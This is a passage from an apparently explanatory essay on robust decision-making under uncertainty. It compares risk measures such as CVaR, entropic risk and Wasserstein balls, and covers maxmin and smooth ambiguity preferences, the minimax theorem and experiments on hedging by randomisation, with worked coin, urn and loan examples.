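Kuhn and colleagues describe another adversary with this structure, limited by total variation. It can move a share r of the probability anywhere, so it moves that share from the best outcomes to the worst. The value is r times the worst payoff plus (1 − r) times CVaR at level 1 − r. With r = 12%, the probability of tails again rises to 62%.

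### The same coin, a different loan

All of these agents would pay about $38 for the coin. We now offer them the loan from the previous section, which has a 4% chance of losing $100 and otherwise earns $5. It makes 80 cents on average.

| Risk measure | Tails, from 50% | Value of the coin | Default, from 4% | Value of the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | 62.5% | $37.50 | 5.0% | −$0.25 |
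| Entropic, λ = 0.01 | 73.1% | $37.99 | 10.6% | −$2.17 |
| Chi-squared ball, r = 0.0576 | 62% | $38.00 | 8.7% | −$4.14 |
| Relative-entropy ball, r = 0.029 | 62% | $38.00 | 9.5% | −$5.01 |
| Distortion, w(s) = s^0.69 | 62% | $38.01 | 10.8% | −$6.39 |
| Total variation, r = 12% | 62% | $38.00 | 16% | −$11.80 |
| 76% average, 24% worst payoff | 62% | $38.00 | 27% | −$23.39 |

Every agent turns the loan down, but one would accept it for an extra 25 cents and another would want more than $23. The measures treat rare losses very differently. CVaR applies the same cap to common and rare outcomes, so it makes default only 1.25 times as likely. The agent that gives 24% of the weight to the worst payoff makes default almost seven times as likely, and would add 24 percentage points to the probability of default even if that probability were one in a million. An experimenter who tests an agent only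 on fair coins can't tell these adversaries apart, so can't predict how the agent will respond to unlikely disasters.

The entropic agent is a special case in the table because its value includes a penalty. It treats default as more likely than the agent with the relative-entropy ball does, yet it dislikes the loan less. Inferring the adversary's probabilities from an agent's prices therefore requires knowing whether those prices include a penalty.

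### Multiplying the stakes

Suppose we go back to the coin and multiply the prize by ten.

| Prize | Tails under CVaR, α = 0.8 | CVaR value | Tails under entropic risk, λ = 0.01 | Entropic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 62.5% | $3.75 | 52.5% | $4.88 |
| $100 | 62.5% | $37.50 | 73.1% | $37.99 |
| $1,000 | 62.5% | $375 | 99.995% | $69.31 |

CVaR limits its adversary with a cap on probabilities that doesn't depend on the money at stake, so the adversary's best reweighting is the same for a $10 prize as for a $1,000 prize. The same is true of the other coherent measures in the loan table, which are all but the entropic one. The entropic adversary distorts probabilities more as the stakes grow. Its penalty stays at $100 per unit of relative entropy, but when the stakes are ten times larger, each percentage point it shifts from heads to tails lowers the expected payoff by $10 instead of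 $1, so it shifts many more points.

*Avellaneda-Stoikov and Cartea-Jaimungal as One Framework* (2026), a study of traders who quote prices to buy and sell, puts the effect of scale into one identity. If V_λ is the entropic value with coefficient λ, then

V_λ(kX) = k V_{kλ}(X).

Multiplying the stakes by ten therefore has the same effect as making the agent ten times as risk-averse and then multiplying its valuation by ten. At λ = 0.1 the $100 toss is worth $6.93, and ten times that is the $69.31 in the table. By this measure, a trader who doubles every position more than doubles their risk.

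The relative-entropy ball shows that the adversary's power grows with the prize because of the penalty, not because of relative entropy itself. The ball limits how far the adversary can distort the probabilities, so when the prize rises tenfold, the probability of tails stays at 62% and the implied λ falls from about 0.0049 to 0.00049.

There is also a ceiling on what an entropic agent will pay. Let m be the worst payoff and p its probability under P. The adversary can always put all its weight on m, which uses ln(1/p) units of relative entropy, so

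V(X) ≤ m + (1/λ) ln(1/p).

For the coin at λ = 0.01, the ceiling is $69.31, however large the prize. Because of the logarithm, the ceiling rises very slowly as the bad outcome becomes less likely. The agent will pay at most $1,381.55 for a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of paying nothing, even if the gamble otherwise pays a billion dollars.

The choice between α and λ therefore affects how the designer handles units. λ is a rate per dollar, so it has to be rescaled when the unit of money changes, while α is a share and stays the same. If the designer switches the accounts from dollars to cents without dividing λ by 100, the agent will treat a $1 prize as it used to treat a $100 prize.

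### Long tails

When a payoff has no worst case, the choice of risk measure can determine whether the agent has a usable valuation. *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures* (Jin, Laeven and colleagues, 2024) works through the main cases. Suppose that P makes large losses very unlikely, but the true distribution has a heavier tail, so its probabilities shrink more slowly as losses grow. The ratio of the true probabilities to those under P then increases without limit and eventually exceeds any cap of 1/α, so CVaR's ambiguity set excludes every such distribution. Its adversary can make known bad outcomes more likely but can't make the tail heavier, and Jin and colleagues point out that heavy-tailed losses are often the real threat in finance.

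Entropic risk has the opposite problem, because it can give extreme losses too much weight. The weight exp(−λx) grows exponentially with the size of a loss, so the agent's valuation is finite only if P's probabilities shrink at least roughly that fast. They do for a normal distribution. But if losses are log-normal, a common model in finance with a finite average, the valuation is minus infinity for any λ above zero, and the agent would refuse the gamble at any price. Giving the adversary a fixed budget instead doesn't help. Breuer and Csiszár prove that in such cases even the smallest relative-entropy ball contains distributions with arbitrarily low expected payoffs.

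### Outcomes that the reference belief rules out

Under CVaR, entropic risk and the chi-squared ball, the adversary multiplies P's probabilities, so an event with zero probability under P stays at zero. Suppose the agent would lose $1,000 if the coin landed on its edge. If P gives the edge a probability of one in a million, the entropic adversary raises it to about 3%, and the value of the toss drops from $37.99 to $34.82. CVaR's adversary raises it to only 1.25 in a million, which lowers the value by about a tenth of a cent. If P gives the edge zero probability, neither value changes, however large the loss.

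These agents are therefore cautious only about dangers that their reference belief includes. A higher λ or a lower α strengthens the adversary, but it still can't give any probability to an event that the reference belief excludes.

Breuer and Csiszár acknowledge the objection but don't think it is serious in practice, because the analyst can add distributions that are close to those already in the set and give nearly the same expected payoffs. That works when P has skipped a value between two others, such as a share price of $40.01 in a model that allows only whole dollars, but not for the coin landing on its edge, which is dangerous because its payoff is unlike the others.

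Some other distances let the adversary put weight on new outcomes, and Kuhn and colleagues list them. Relative entropy and the chi-squared distance used above are infinite when the adversary does this, whereas total variation stays finite, as do the versions of relative entropy and chi-squared that swap P and Q. Many applications that use these finite distances still forbid new outcomes, because that makes the calculations easier. However, these distances don't depend on how far the new outcomes are from the old ones. Total variation is the same whether the adversary moves 1% of the probability from a price of $40 to $40.01 or from $40 to zero.

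Kuhn and colleagues explain the Wasserstein distance by comparing P and Q to two piles of sand. The distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by how far it moves. The adversary may choose any Q within a distance r of P, even one that puts probability on outcomes that had none under P.

To apply this to the coin, the designer has to choose a distance between the outcomes. Let heads and tails be one unit apart and set r = 0.12, so that the adversary can move 12% of the probability from heads to tails. With only these two outcomes, the toss is worth $38. Then add landing on the edge as a third outcome, with a loss of $1,000 and probability zero under P.

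- If the edge is one unit from each face, the adversary moves 12% from heads to the edge, and the toss is worth −$82.
- If it is ten units away, the adversary can afford to move only 1.2%, and the toss is worth $36.80.
- If it is more than eleven units away, moving probability to tails does more damage for the same work, and the value returns to $38.

The agent's caution about an event that P rules out thus depends entirely on the chosen distance. The choice is fairly natural for prices or temperatures, but for a kind of accident that nobody has seen before, it is hard to say what would make one distance more accurate than another.

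When the state is a number or a list of numbers, there is often a simple formula. Let the payoff be a concave function of the state, and let L be its steepest slope. If the state can take any value, Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst case is

V(X) = E_P[X] − rL.

For example, suppose a farm loses $100 of income for each degree of extra summer warmth. An adversary that can move the temperature distribution by half a degree takes $50 off the farm's expected income. It can make every summer half a degree warmer, or make one summer in a hundred 50 degrees warmer. The formula contains no variance, so this adversary penalises the farm equally for depending on the temperature whether its summers are steady or erratic under P.

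The 2016 paper *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* compares the worst cases from a Wasserstein ball with those from a ball based on one of the swapped versions of relative entropy, and finds the Wasserstein ones more realistic. This favours the Wasserstein method where the state has a natural scale. Unlike any of the ratio-based measures, the method can also make a deduction for risk when P assigns all its probability to one outcome. If P did so for next summer's temperature, an agent using CVaR or entropic risk would value the farm's income at its full amount, while the Wasserstein agent would still deduct $50.

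## Is there one pessimistic belief behind all of the agent's choices?

The adversary moves after the agent and picks the worst belief for each action separately, so the beliefs behind the agent's different choices can contradict one another.

Suppose an event E has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent can bet on E or against it. Either bet pays $100 if it wins and nothing if it loses. The adversary gives E a probability of 0.4 for the bet on E and 0.6 for the bet against it. Each bet is then worth $40 to the agent, who would rather have a sure $45.

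No single probability can explain both preferences. Suppose the agent gave E a probability p and maximised expected value. It would prefer the $45 to the first bet only if 45 > 100p, and to the second only if 45 > 100(1 − p). Adding the two inequalities gives 90 > 100, which is false.

The same argument works for agents that don't value every dollar equally, provided all the bets have the same prize. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, use one urn with 49 white and 51 red balls and another with 100 balls that are green or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone who would rather bet on white than on either green or yellow would have to give green and yellow a probability of at most 49% each, but one of them is certain to be drawn from the second urn.

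The contradiction arises only when different options do badly in different states. If every option pays at least as much when E happens as when it doesn't, the adversary can use 0.4 for all of them. Anyone who watched only those choices would conclude that the agent thinks E has a 40% chance.

### Fixed pessimism

A fixed pessimist, by contrast, uses the same distribution Q to value every gamble X, with V(X) = E_Q[X], so its ambiguity set contains only Q.

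We also need to define "pessimistic", because no belief is pessimistic about every bet. If Q lowers the expected payoff of a bet, it raises the expected payoff for whoever takes the other side. The designer must therefore choose a benchmark gamble B in advance, such as a factory's profits under normal operation. Q is pessimistic if E_Q[B] < E_P[B], where P is the reference belief.

Suppose the designer regards E as the good outcome and sets Q(E) = 0.4. This agent values the bet on E at $40, as before, but it values the bet against E at $60, so it prefers that bet to the $45.

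A fixed pessimist also gains nothing from hedging, because the value of two gambles held together is the sum of their separate values. Gumen, Ok and Savochkin (2014), in *Decision-Making under Subjective Risk*, use "pessimism" differently, to mean a preference for hedging. They quote a joke that fits this kind of pessimist: if the chance of something good is 50-50, something bad happens 90% of the time. The joke describes an adversary that responds to whatever the agent hopes for.

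*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) defends the preference for hedging with an example of two bets, one paying 1 in the first state and the other paying 1 in the second. An agent that knows nothing about the states may well be indifferent between the bets, but it can reasonably prefer an even mixture of them to either bet alone, because the mixture pays the same in both states. This preference violates the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option never changes their ranking. If an agent that judges each option by its worst case over a set of beliefs also satisfies the axiom, the set must contain only one belief.

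### The minimax theorem

An agent that can randomise has another way to hedge. Suppose it bets on E with probability w and against E otherwise. If the true chance of E is p, its expected payoff is

100[wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)].

At w = 0.5 this equals $50 for every p. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose its bet, it has an even chance of winning whatever the chance of E, so the adversary cannot lower its expected payoff.

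The minimax theorem generalises this example and supplies a belief to go with the policy. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions and the ambiguity set S is closed and convex. Let π be a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, and let E_Q[π] be its expected payoff under Q. Then

max over π of min over Q in S of E_Q[π] = min over Q in S of max over π of E_Q[π].

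On the left side, the agent commits to a policy before the adversary responds, while on the right, the adversary commits to a belief first. Moving second never hurts, so the left side is never larger than the right. By the theorem, the two sides are equal. In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) present the theorem as a variant of John von Neumann's theorem of 1928. They also prove versions for infinitely many states under further conditions.

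A belief that achieves the minimum on the right is a least favourable prior, Q*. Even the best available policy does worse under Q* than it could under any other belief in the set. Together with the agent's optimal policy π*, it forms a saddle point, which means that for every policy π and every Q in S,

E_Q*[π] ≤ E_Q*[π*] ≤ E_Q[π*].

The first inequality means that no policy does better than π* under Q*, so π* is Bayes-optimal for an agent that believes Q*. The second means that Q* is the worst belief for π*. π* therefore has the best worst case, because any other policy π earns at most E_Q*[π] in its own worst case, which is at most E_Q*[π*], the worst-case value of π*.

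In the example, an agent that knows p does best to bet on the likelier side, for an expected payoff of $100 × max(p, 1 − p). This payoff is lowest, at $50, when p = 0.5, so the least favourable prior is 0.5. The optimal policy is the fair mixture of the two bets. The agent prefers this mixture to the $45, although it would take the $45 over either bet alone.

Both randomisation and convexity are necessary here. If the agent can't randomise, the left side is only $45 (or $40 without the sure payment), while the right side stays at $50. If the set contains only the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, the agent can guarantee only $50 when it moves first, but an adversary that moves first must leave the agent a bet worth $60.

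The least favourable prior isn't tilted towards either outcome and is unfavourable only because it gives the agent so little to exploit. Grünwald and Dawid define the entropy of a belief as the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve under it, and show that the least favourable prior is the belief in the set with the highest entropy. This matches the usual entropy of information theory when the loss is the logarithmic score for probability forecasts. Other losses and sets of actions give other entropies, and often a different Q*.

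Knowing Q* isn't always enough to find the agent's policy. At p = 0.5, every mixture of the two bets has an expected payoff of $50, including always betting on E. An agent that believed 0.5 might always bet on E, and would average $40 if the true probability were 0.4. Only the fair mixture is worth $50 under every belief in the set. Grünwald and Dawid find the same problem when the task is to guess which of two outcomes will happen. The problem doesn't arise when the task is to forecast a probability and the penalty is the squared error, because each belief then has only one best forecast.

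Randomising can greatly raise the worst-case expected value. *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty* (Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2016) gives the example of a manager who must choose one of five projects whose chances of success are uncertain. The best single project has a worst-case expected value of $0.50 million. Choosing at random among three projects, with probabilities of 47%, 30% and 23%, raises this to $1.48 million. The adversary has a limited total amount of error to divide among the projects, so it can't make all three as bad as it could make one.

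### When the coin lands first

The hedge works only if the adversary has to choose its belief without knowing how the coin landed. If it knows the result, it assigns E a probability of 0.4 when the coin selects the bet on E and 0.6 when the coin selects the bet against it. The agent then gets the average of the two worst cases, ½ × $40 + ½ × $40 = $40, instead of the $50 it gets when the adversary must use one belief for both bets.

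Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, illustrate the point with a fair coin and an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays $10 if the coin lands heads and the ball is red, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is black. If we imagine drawing the ball first, the coin then decides whether the bet pays, so the odds are known to be even. If we imagine tossing the coin first, we are left with a bet on red or on black at unknown odds. They argue that either order can be appropriate, depending on the application. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, also treats timing as crucial.

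Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, model an intermediate case, in which the agent thinks nature settles part of the uncertainty before the agent moves and the rest afterwards. For example, suppose nature first decides whether the chance of E lies between 0.4 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 0.6, then picks the exact figure after seeing the agent's bet. In the lower range, the bet on E is worth $40 and the bet against it $50, and in the upper range these values are reversed. A fair coin flip between the two bets is worth $45 in either range, so randomising recovers half of what the agent would lose to ambiguity.

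Even an agent that gets the order right has to stick to the result. Kuzmics and colleagues point out that an ambiguity-averse agent will want to toss the coin again, and may keep doing so indefinitely. After heads, our agent holds a bet on E that it values at $40, but it values another toss at $50. Someone who charged $5 per toss could keep collecting from it. To follow the minimax policy, the agent needs a way to commit, such as a third party who tosses the coin and places the bet.

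The adversary must also be unable to reweight the coin the agent uses to randomise. Delage and colleagues prove that, when the odds are known, randomising never helps an agent that uses conditional value at risk (CVaR) or entropic risk. For example, a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads is worth $37.50 under CVaR at level 0.8, and so is the same bet on tails. If the agent tosses a second fair coin to choose between them, it still has a 50% chance of $100, so the value stays at $37.50. Here the adversary can reweight both coins together and make the losing combinations 1.25 times as likely.

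Randomising can even lower the value. At level 0.5, CVaR assigns −$1 each to a sure loss of $1 and a 25% chance of losing $2, but it assigns −$1.25 to a fair coin flip between them.

### How the available options change the belief

The least favourable prior depends on what the agent can do, so adding an option can change it even if the agent learns nothing about E. In the table, the agent can randomise and commit, and the chance of E is between 40% and 60% throughout.

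| Options | Least favourable chance of E | Optimal policy | Worst-case expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 bet on E, sure $45 | 40% to 45% | take the $45 | $45 |
| $100 bet against E, sure $45 | 55% to 60% | take the $45 | $45 |
| Both $100 bets, sure $45 | 50% | bet on E half the time | $50 |
| The same, but the bet on E pays $120 | 45.5% | bet on E 45.5% of the time | $54.55 |

Adding the bet against E to the first set of options makes the agent give up the $45, even though it values the new bet at only $40, because the new bet hedges the old one. The probability the adversary chooses also depends on the prize. When the bet on E pays $120, the adversary lowers the chance of E until both bets have the same expected payoff.

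Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes that an agent using the minimax rule always chooses as if it had one belief, even if its preferences fit no single belief. This result is compatible with the table because it applies to each decision problem as a whole. The first two rows are separate problems, and no belief is least favourable in both.

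One belief can explain the agent's choices in both problems if the agent plans for them together. Suppose the agent commits to a plan before a fair coin decides which of the first two sets of options it faces. If it plans to bet in either case, its expected payoff is ½ × 100p + ½ × 100(1 − p) = $50, whatever the chance of E. This is more than the $45, and an agent with the single belief 0.5 would also plan to bet in either case. So whether one belief lies behind all of an agent's choices depends on whether the agent makes them one at a time or as parts of a single plan.

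### Comparing the two agents

Both agents rank all gambles by a single number, so neither will prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The fixed pessimist also obeys the independence axiom. It can value each gamble separately and add up the results, whereas an agent with a larger ambiguity set has to consider all its gambles together.

An agent can lose money by valuing each bet in isolation. Suppose it owns both $100 bets, which together guarantee $100. If it values them separately, it will sell each one for $41, and so exchange a certain $100 for $82. If it considers its whole position, it will refuse the first sale, because $41 plus the remaining bet is worth only $81. A fixed pessimist can't lose money this way, because its prices for the two bets always add up to $100.

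But a fixed pessimist loses money on average to anyone with better beliefs. If E really has a 50% chance, a pessimist that puts it at 40% will pay up to $60 for a bet against E that is worth $50. The agent with the ambiguity set won't pay more than $40 for either bet, so it never pays more than a bet is worth under any belief in its set. Its mistake is to turn down good bets. If it is offered the two bets separately for $45 each, it rejects both, although buying both would guarantee a $10 profit.

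Fixed pessimism is much easier to build, because the designer changes the probabilities once and leaves the rest of an ordinary expected-value maximiser alone. The Golden Handcuffs agent, a proposed AI design, also relies on a single belief. This is reasonable when the same events are bad for almost everything the agent might do. But because the agent overestimates the probability of a disaster, it overvalues actions that turn out well in one. A factory agent that exaggerates the risk of a supplier's collapse will keep more spare parts, but it will also overpay for a contract that pays out if the supplier collapses.

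A designer who wants the minimax policy has to specify a set of beliefs and solve for the best mixture of actions. With finitely many states and a set with flat sides, this is a linear program that maximises v subject to the policy earning at least v under each corner of the set. This is a standard calculation if the set doesn't have too many corners. The agent also needs a source of randomness that is independent of the events it bets on, and a way to commit to the result.

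### Telling the two apart from choices

We can test for a single pessimistic belief by adding the agent's certainty equivalents for two opposite bets. The fixed pessimist's values for the $100 bets on E and against E add up to $100, while those of the agent with the ambiguity set add up to $80. A total below $100 rules out fixed pessimism as defined here, but it doesn't show that the agent is unsure of the odds. For example, the agent with constant absolute risk aversion from earlier sections values bets on heads and on tails of a fair coin at about $76 in total.

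Kuzmics and colleagues use the same prize for every bet, which removes the effect of a curved utility function. Their test can still miss an agent that also distorts known odds. Dean and Ortoleva's *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging* analyses such agents. Suppose one treats the 49% chance of white as 39%, and treats green and yellow as having a 40% chance each. It will bet on green or yellow, as an agent with one belief would, even though its worst-case beliefs about those two colours contradict each other.

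The number of questions also matters, because experimenters often ask several and pay for one picked at random, which gives participants a hedge like the plan described above. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, measured the effect with more than 400 people. One bag held a red chip and a blue chip, and the other held two chips of unknown colours. A winning bet paid €10 with the first bag and €10.20 with the second. When participants answered only one question, about half chose the bag with known odds. When they answered separate questions about red and blue and were paid for one at random, only 25% to 29% chose the known bag for both colours. Selecting the paid question before rather than after drawing the chips made little difference, though the order matters in theory.

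A more direct test is to offer the randomised bet as an option. An agent with a single belief values a mixture of bets at the average of their values, so a fixed pessimist never strictly prefers the mixture to the best of those bets, but an agent with an ambiguity set may. In one version of their experiment, Kuzmics and colleagues added a fourth option, in which a third party tossed a coin after the draw to choose between green and yellow. This option has a 50% chance of winning, compared with 49% for white.

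Some participants first watched two short videos, one explaining the hedge and the other pointing out that the odds are unknown once we know how the coin landed. Of these participants, 58% chose white when there was no coin option and 23% when there was. We would expect this drop if many of them had no single belief about the second urn and couldn't commit to a coin toss on their own. The 23% who chose white when they could have chosen the coin did so although the coin was better whatever the urn contained, which fits neither a single belief nor the worst case over a set. Without the videos, the figures were 45% and 37%, and the difference was not statistically significant. We may therefore learn little from this test about an agent that doesn't understand the hedge.

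## How does aversion to ambiguity differ from aversion to risk?

Daniel Ellsberg's classic 1961 demonstration uses two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A player picks an urn and a colour, draws a ball and wins $100 if it has that colour. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but they would rather draw from the urn with known odds.

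As with the urns of Kuzmics and colleagues, no single probability fits these preferences, because either red or black must have a chance of at least 50% in the second urn. The argument applies to anyone who judges a bet only by the probabilities of its payoffs and likes a higher chance of winning, including agents with the law-invariant risk measures from earlier sections. Making such an agent more risk-averse lowers the value of all the bets, but can't make it prefer the first urn to both colours in the second. Epstein and Schneider (2010) point out in *Ambiguity and Asset Markets* that investors usually don't know the odds either.

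*Vector Expected Utility and Attitudes Toward Variation* (Siniscalchi, 2009) also describes Ellsberg's one-urn version, with a $10 prize. The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. The most common choice is to bet on red rather than blue, but on "blue or green" rather than "red or green". The second pair of bets only adds green to both sides of the first, yet the preference reverses. Adding green to blue removes the ambiguity, because exactly 60 balls are blue or green, while adding green to red introduces ambiguity.

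### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

Maxmin expected utility can explain both sets of choices. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved which preferences lead to it. They considered acts that give the agent a lottery with known odds in each state. To mix two acts f and g in equal parts, we give the agent an even chance of f's lottery and of g's in every state. Their axioms are:

- Order: the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
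- Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixtures of f and h are better than g and others are worse.
- Monotonicity: if f's lottery is at least as good as g's in every state, then f is at least as good as g.
- Certainty-independence: if h gives the same lottery in every state, the agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h.
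- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between f and g, it finds any mixture of them at least as good as either.

An agent obeys these axioms if and only if there are a utility function u and a non-empty, closed, convex set S of beliefs such that it ranks acts by

V(f) = min over Q in S of E_Q[u(f)].

Unless the agent is indifferent between all acts, there is only one such set, and the utility function is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

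Certainty-independence was new in 1989. The full independence axiom allows h to be any act, so it rules out the preference for hedging described in the previous section. Certainty-independence permits that preference because it applies only when h is the same in every state and so can't hedge anything. Gilboa and Marinacci compare mixing in such an act to changing the unit of measurement.

For the one-urn version, let S contain every belief that gives red a chance of one third and blue any chance from zero to two thirds. If the agent values each dollar equally, the $10 bet on red is worth $3.33 and the bet on blue is worth nothing. The bet on "red or green" is worth $3.33 and the bet on "blue or green" is worth $6.67. These values match the usual choices.

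### The same theorem with utility in place of money

The proof turns these axioms into the four axioms for coherent risk measures. If we write down the expected utility of an act's lottery in each state, the act becomes a list of numbers, like a gamble.

Monotonicity carries over directly. Mixing an act with one that has zero utility in every state shrinks the act's utilities by the same factor, so certainty-independence gives the scaling axiom. Mixing in other constant acts gives the sure-money axiom, with the sure amount measured in utility instead of cash.

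For pooling, suppose first that X and Y have the same value. By uncertainty aversion,

V(½X + ½Y) ≥ V(X) = ½V(X) + ½V(Y),

and doubling both sides gives V(X + Y) ≥ V(X) + V(Y). If X is worth more than Y, we can add the difference to Y as a sure amount, apply the same argument and then subtract it again. With all four axioms in place, a separating hyperplane supplies the beliefs, as it did for coherent risk measures.

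Breuer and Csiszár note that an agent that ranks portfolios by a coherent risk measure has maxmin preferences, and that an agent with maxmin preferences acts as if it were minimising a coherent risk measure of its utility.

A maxmin agent can be averse to both risk and ambiguity if it evaluates bets by their worst-case expected utility rather than their worst-case expected winnings. Suppose its utility is the square root of its winnings and it thinks the chance of red in the second urn is between 40% and 60%. A $100 bet on the first urn has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so it is worth $25 to the agent. A bet on the second has a worst-case expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it is worth $16. That is $34 less than the average payoff of $50 at even odds. The curve of the utility function accounts for $25 of the difference, and the adversary's choice of the worst-case probability accounts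 for the other $9.

### Which events the adversary may reweight

The formulas for risk aversion and ambiguity aversion can be identical, so the difference must lie in the set of beliefs the adversary can choose from. If an agent uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), its adversary can raise the probability that a fair coin lands on the losing side. But if the agent is averse only to ambiguity, every belief in the set gives heads a 50% chance, so the adversary can change only the odds of the second urn.

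Shen, Van Oosten and Wang (2024), in *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures*, developed a class of risk measures for agents that are averse to both risk and ambiguity. In their example, a portfolio manager has plenty of data on losses from ordinary property insurance but only a short price history for a certain stock. If two positions depend only on the insurance losses and have the same distribution, the manager should treat them as equally risky. The manager has no such reason to equate an insurance position with a stock position, even if the model gives them the same distribution.

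A risk measure is partially law-invariant if it gives equal values to any two gambles that depend only on events with known odds and have the same distribution. It need not do so for other gambles. Shen and colleagues prove that, apart from a technical condition about limits, a coherent risk measure has this property exactly when its adversary treats events with known odds alike. This means that if the adversary may apply a pattern of ratios Q/P to one group of these events, it must also be allowed to apply that pattern to any other group with the same probabilities. The adversary may also leave the probabilities of these events unchanged, as the maxmin adversary does.

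In a small example, the chance of red in the second urn can be anywhere from 40% to 60%, and each bet's value is its lowest CVaR at level 0.8 over that range. For a bet on red, the adversary first chooses the worst model, which raises the chance of losing from 50% to 60%, and then multiplies that chance by 1.25, to 75%. Every agent in the table has a reference belief of 50% for red in the second urn and values each dollar equally.

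| How the agent values a $100 bet | First urn | Second urn, either colour | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $50 | $50 | 50% |
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | $37.50 | $37.50 | 50% |
| Lowest expected value, 40% to 60% | $50 | $40 | 40% |
| Lowest CVaR, 40% to 60% | $37.50 | $25 | 40% |

The last column shows how an experimenter could separate the two attitudes. The matching probability of an event is the known chance of winning that the agent finds as good as a bet on the event. Both bets have the same prize, and any distortion of known odds affects both, so the agent's aversion to risk cancels out. The last agent values a bet on red at $25 and would pay the same for a known 40% chance of $100, so its matching probability for red is 40%. Its matching probabilities for red and black add up to 80%, while the ordinary CVaR agent's add up to 100%.

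An agent can know the odds of individual events without knowing the odds of their combinations. For example, the lender may know that each of the two borrowers from earlier has a 4% chance of default, but not whether they tend to default together. The lender values loans by CVaR at level 0.04, so each loan is worth −$100. If defaults are independent, the pair is worth −$99.20. An adversary that can choose how the defaults coincide lowers this to −$200 by making the borrowers always default together, without changing either borrower's default rate in the underlying model.

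Shen and colleagues also calculate how partial trust changes an investment. Two assets each have an estimated mean return of zero and a standard deviation of 10%, with a correlation of 0.5, but the agent trusts only the distribution of the first. If the agent had no doubt about the second, the least risky portfolio would be an equal split. As the doubt grows, the agent moves its money steadily into the first. The shift is weaker if the second asset's estimated return is 5 or 10 percentage points higher. If the second asset's estimated volatility is low enough, the agent puts everything into it despite serious doubts, because even the adversary's version of that asset is safer than the first.

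### Variational preferences

An adversary that acts on ambiguous events can face a penalty instead of a fixed set. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterised the agents that rank acts by

V(f) = min over Q of { E_Q[u(f)] + c(Q) }.

This is the formula for a convex risk measure, again with utility in place of money. The function u represents the agent's attitude to risk, and the penalty c represents the agent's attitude to ambiguity. If c is zero on a set of beliefs and infinite elsewhere, we get maxmin expected utility. If c is a multiple of the relative entropy from a reference belief, we get the multiplier preferences of Hansen and Sargent, which can be hard to tell apart from ordinary risk aversion.

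Maccheroni and colleagues had to weaken certainty-independence to allow for a penalty. Suppose the agent values each dollar equally and its adversary pays 200(q − 0.5)² dollars to set the chance of red in the second urn to q. As with the coin in an earlier section, a $100 bet is worth $37.50, so the agent would rather have a sure $45. If each option is mixed with a 90% chance of nothing, the sure $45 becomes a 10% chance of $45, worth $4.50. The bet becomes a 10% chance of holding the $100 bet, which has the same expected payoffs as a $10 bet and is worth $4.88, so the agent now prefers the bet.

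Certainty-independence rules out this reversal, but the weaker axiom permits it. The weaker axiom requires only that a preference between two mixtures survive when we replace the constant act in both with another constant act, keeping the same proportions. Gilboa and Marinacci defend weakening the axiom by arguing that an almost constant act involves much less uncertainty, so an agent may reasonably be less cautious about it.

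### The smooth model

Gilboa and Marinacci acknowledge that always assuming the worst model in a set can seem "almost paranoid". In 2005, Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a smooth alternative, in which the agent also has probabilities for the models themselves. Let μₘ be the probability that model m is correct, and let Uₘ be the expected utility of an act under that model. The agent ranks acts by

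V(f) = Σ μₘ φ(Uₘ).

If φ is a straight line, the agent can average its models into a single belief and maximise expected utility as usual. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes acts whose expected utility varies from model to model. An act that depends only on known odds has the same expected utility under every model, so φ doesn't affect how the agent ranks such acts.

A convenient choice is φ(x) = −exp(−κx), where κ measures aversion to ambiguity. Converting V back into utility gives

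W = −(1/κ) ln Σ μₘ exp(−κUₘ).

This is the entropic formula again, with models in place of outcomes, so the same derivation applies:

W = min over ν of { Σ νₘUₘ + (1/κ) D(ν‖μ) }.

The adversary picks new probabilities ν for the models, and its best choice makes νₘ proportional to μₘ exp(−κUₘ). This choice shifts weight toward models under which the act does badly, but doesn't change the probabilities of outcomes within any model.

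Suppose an agent values each dollar equally and thinks the second urn is equally likely to be 20% or 80% red. For a $100 bet on red and κ = 0.01, the adversary raises the probability of the 20% model from 50% to 64.6%. The overall chance of red falls to 41.3%, and the bet is worth $45.57 after adding the penalty. For a bet on black, the adversary shifts the same weight to the 80% model. A bet on the first urn is still worth $50, because the chance of red in that urn is the same under every model.

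Raising κ to 0.1 lowers the value of the bet on red to $26.91. The value returns to $50 as κ approaches zero, and it approaches $20, its worst case over the two models, as κ keeps increasing. Gilboa and Marinacci therefore describe the maxmin rule as an extreme case of the smooth model. The adversary cannot push the chance of red below 20%, whereas the adversary behind entropic risk can push the chance of winning a coin toss arbitrarily close to zero. Gilboa and Marinacci consider it a disadvantage that the smooth model requires a probability for every model, which the agent may not know.

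### Epstein's objection and the reply

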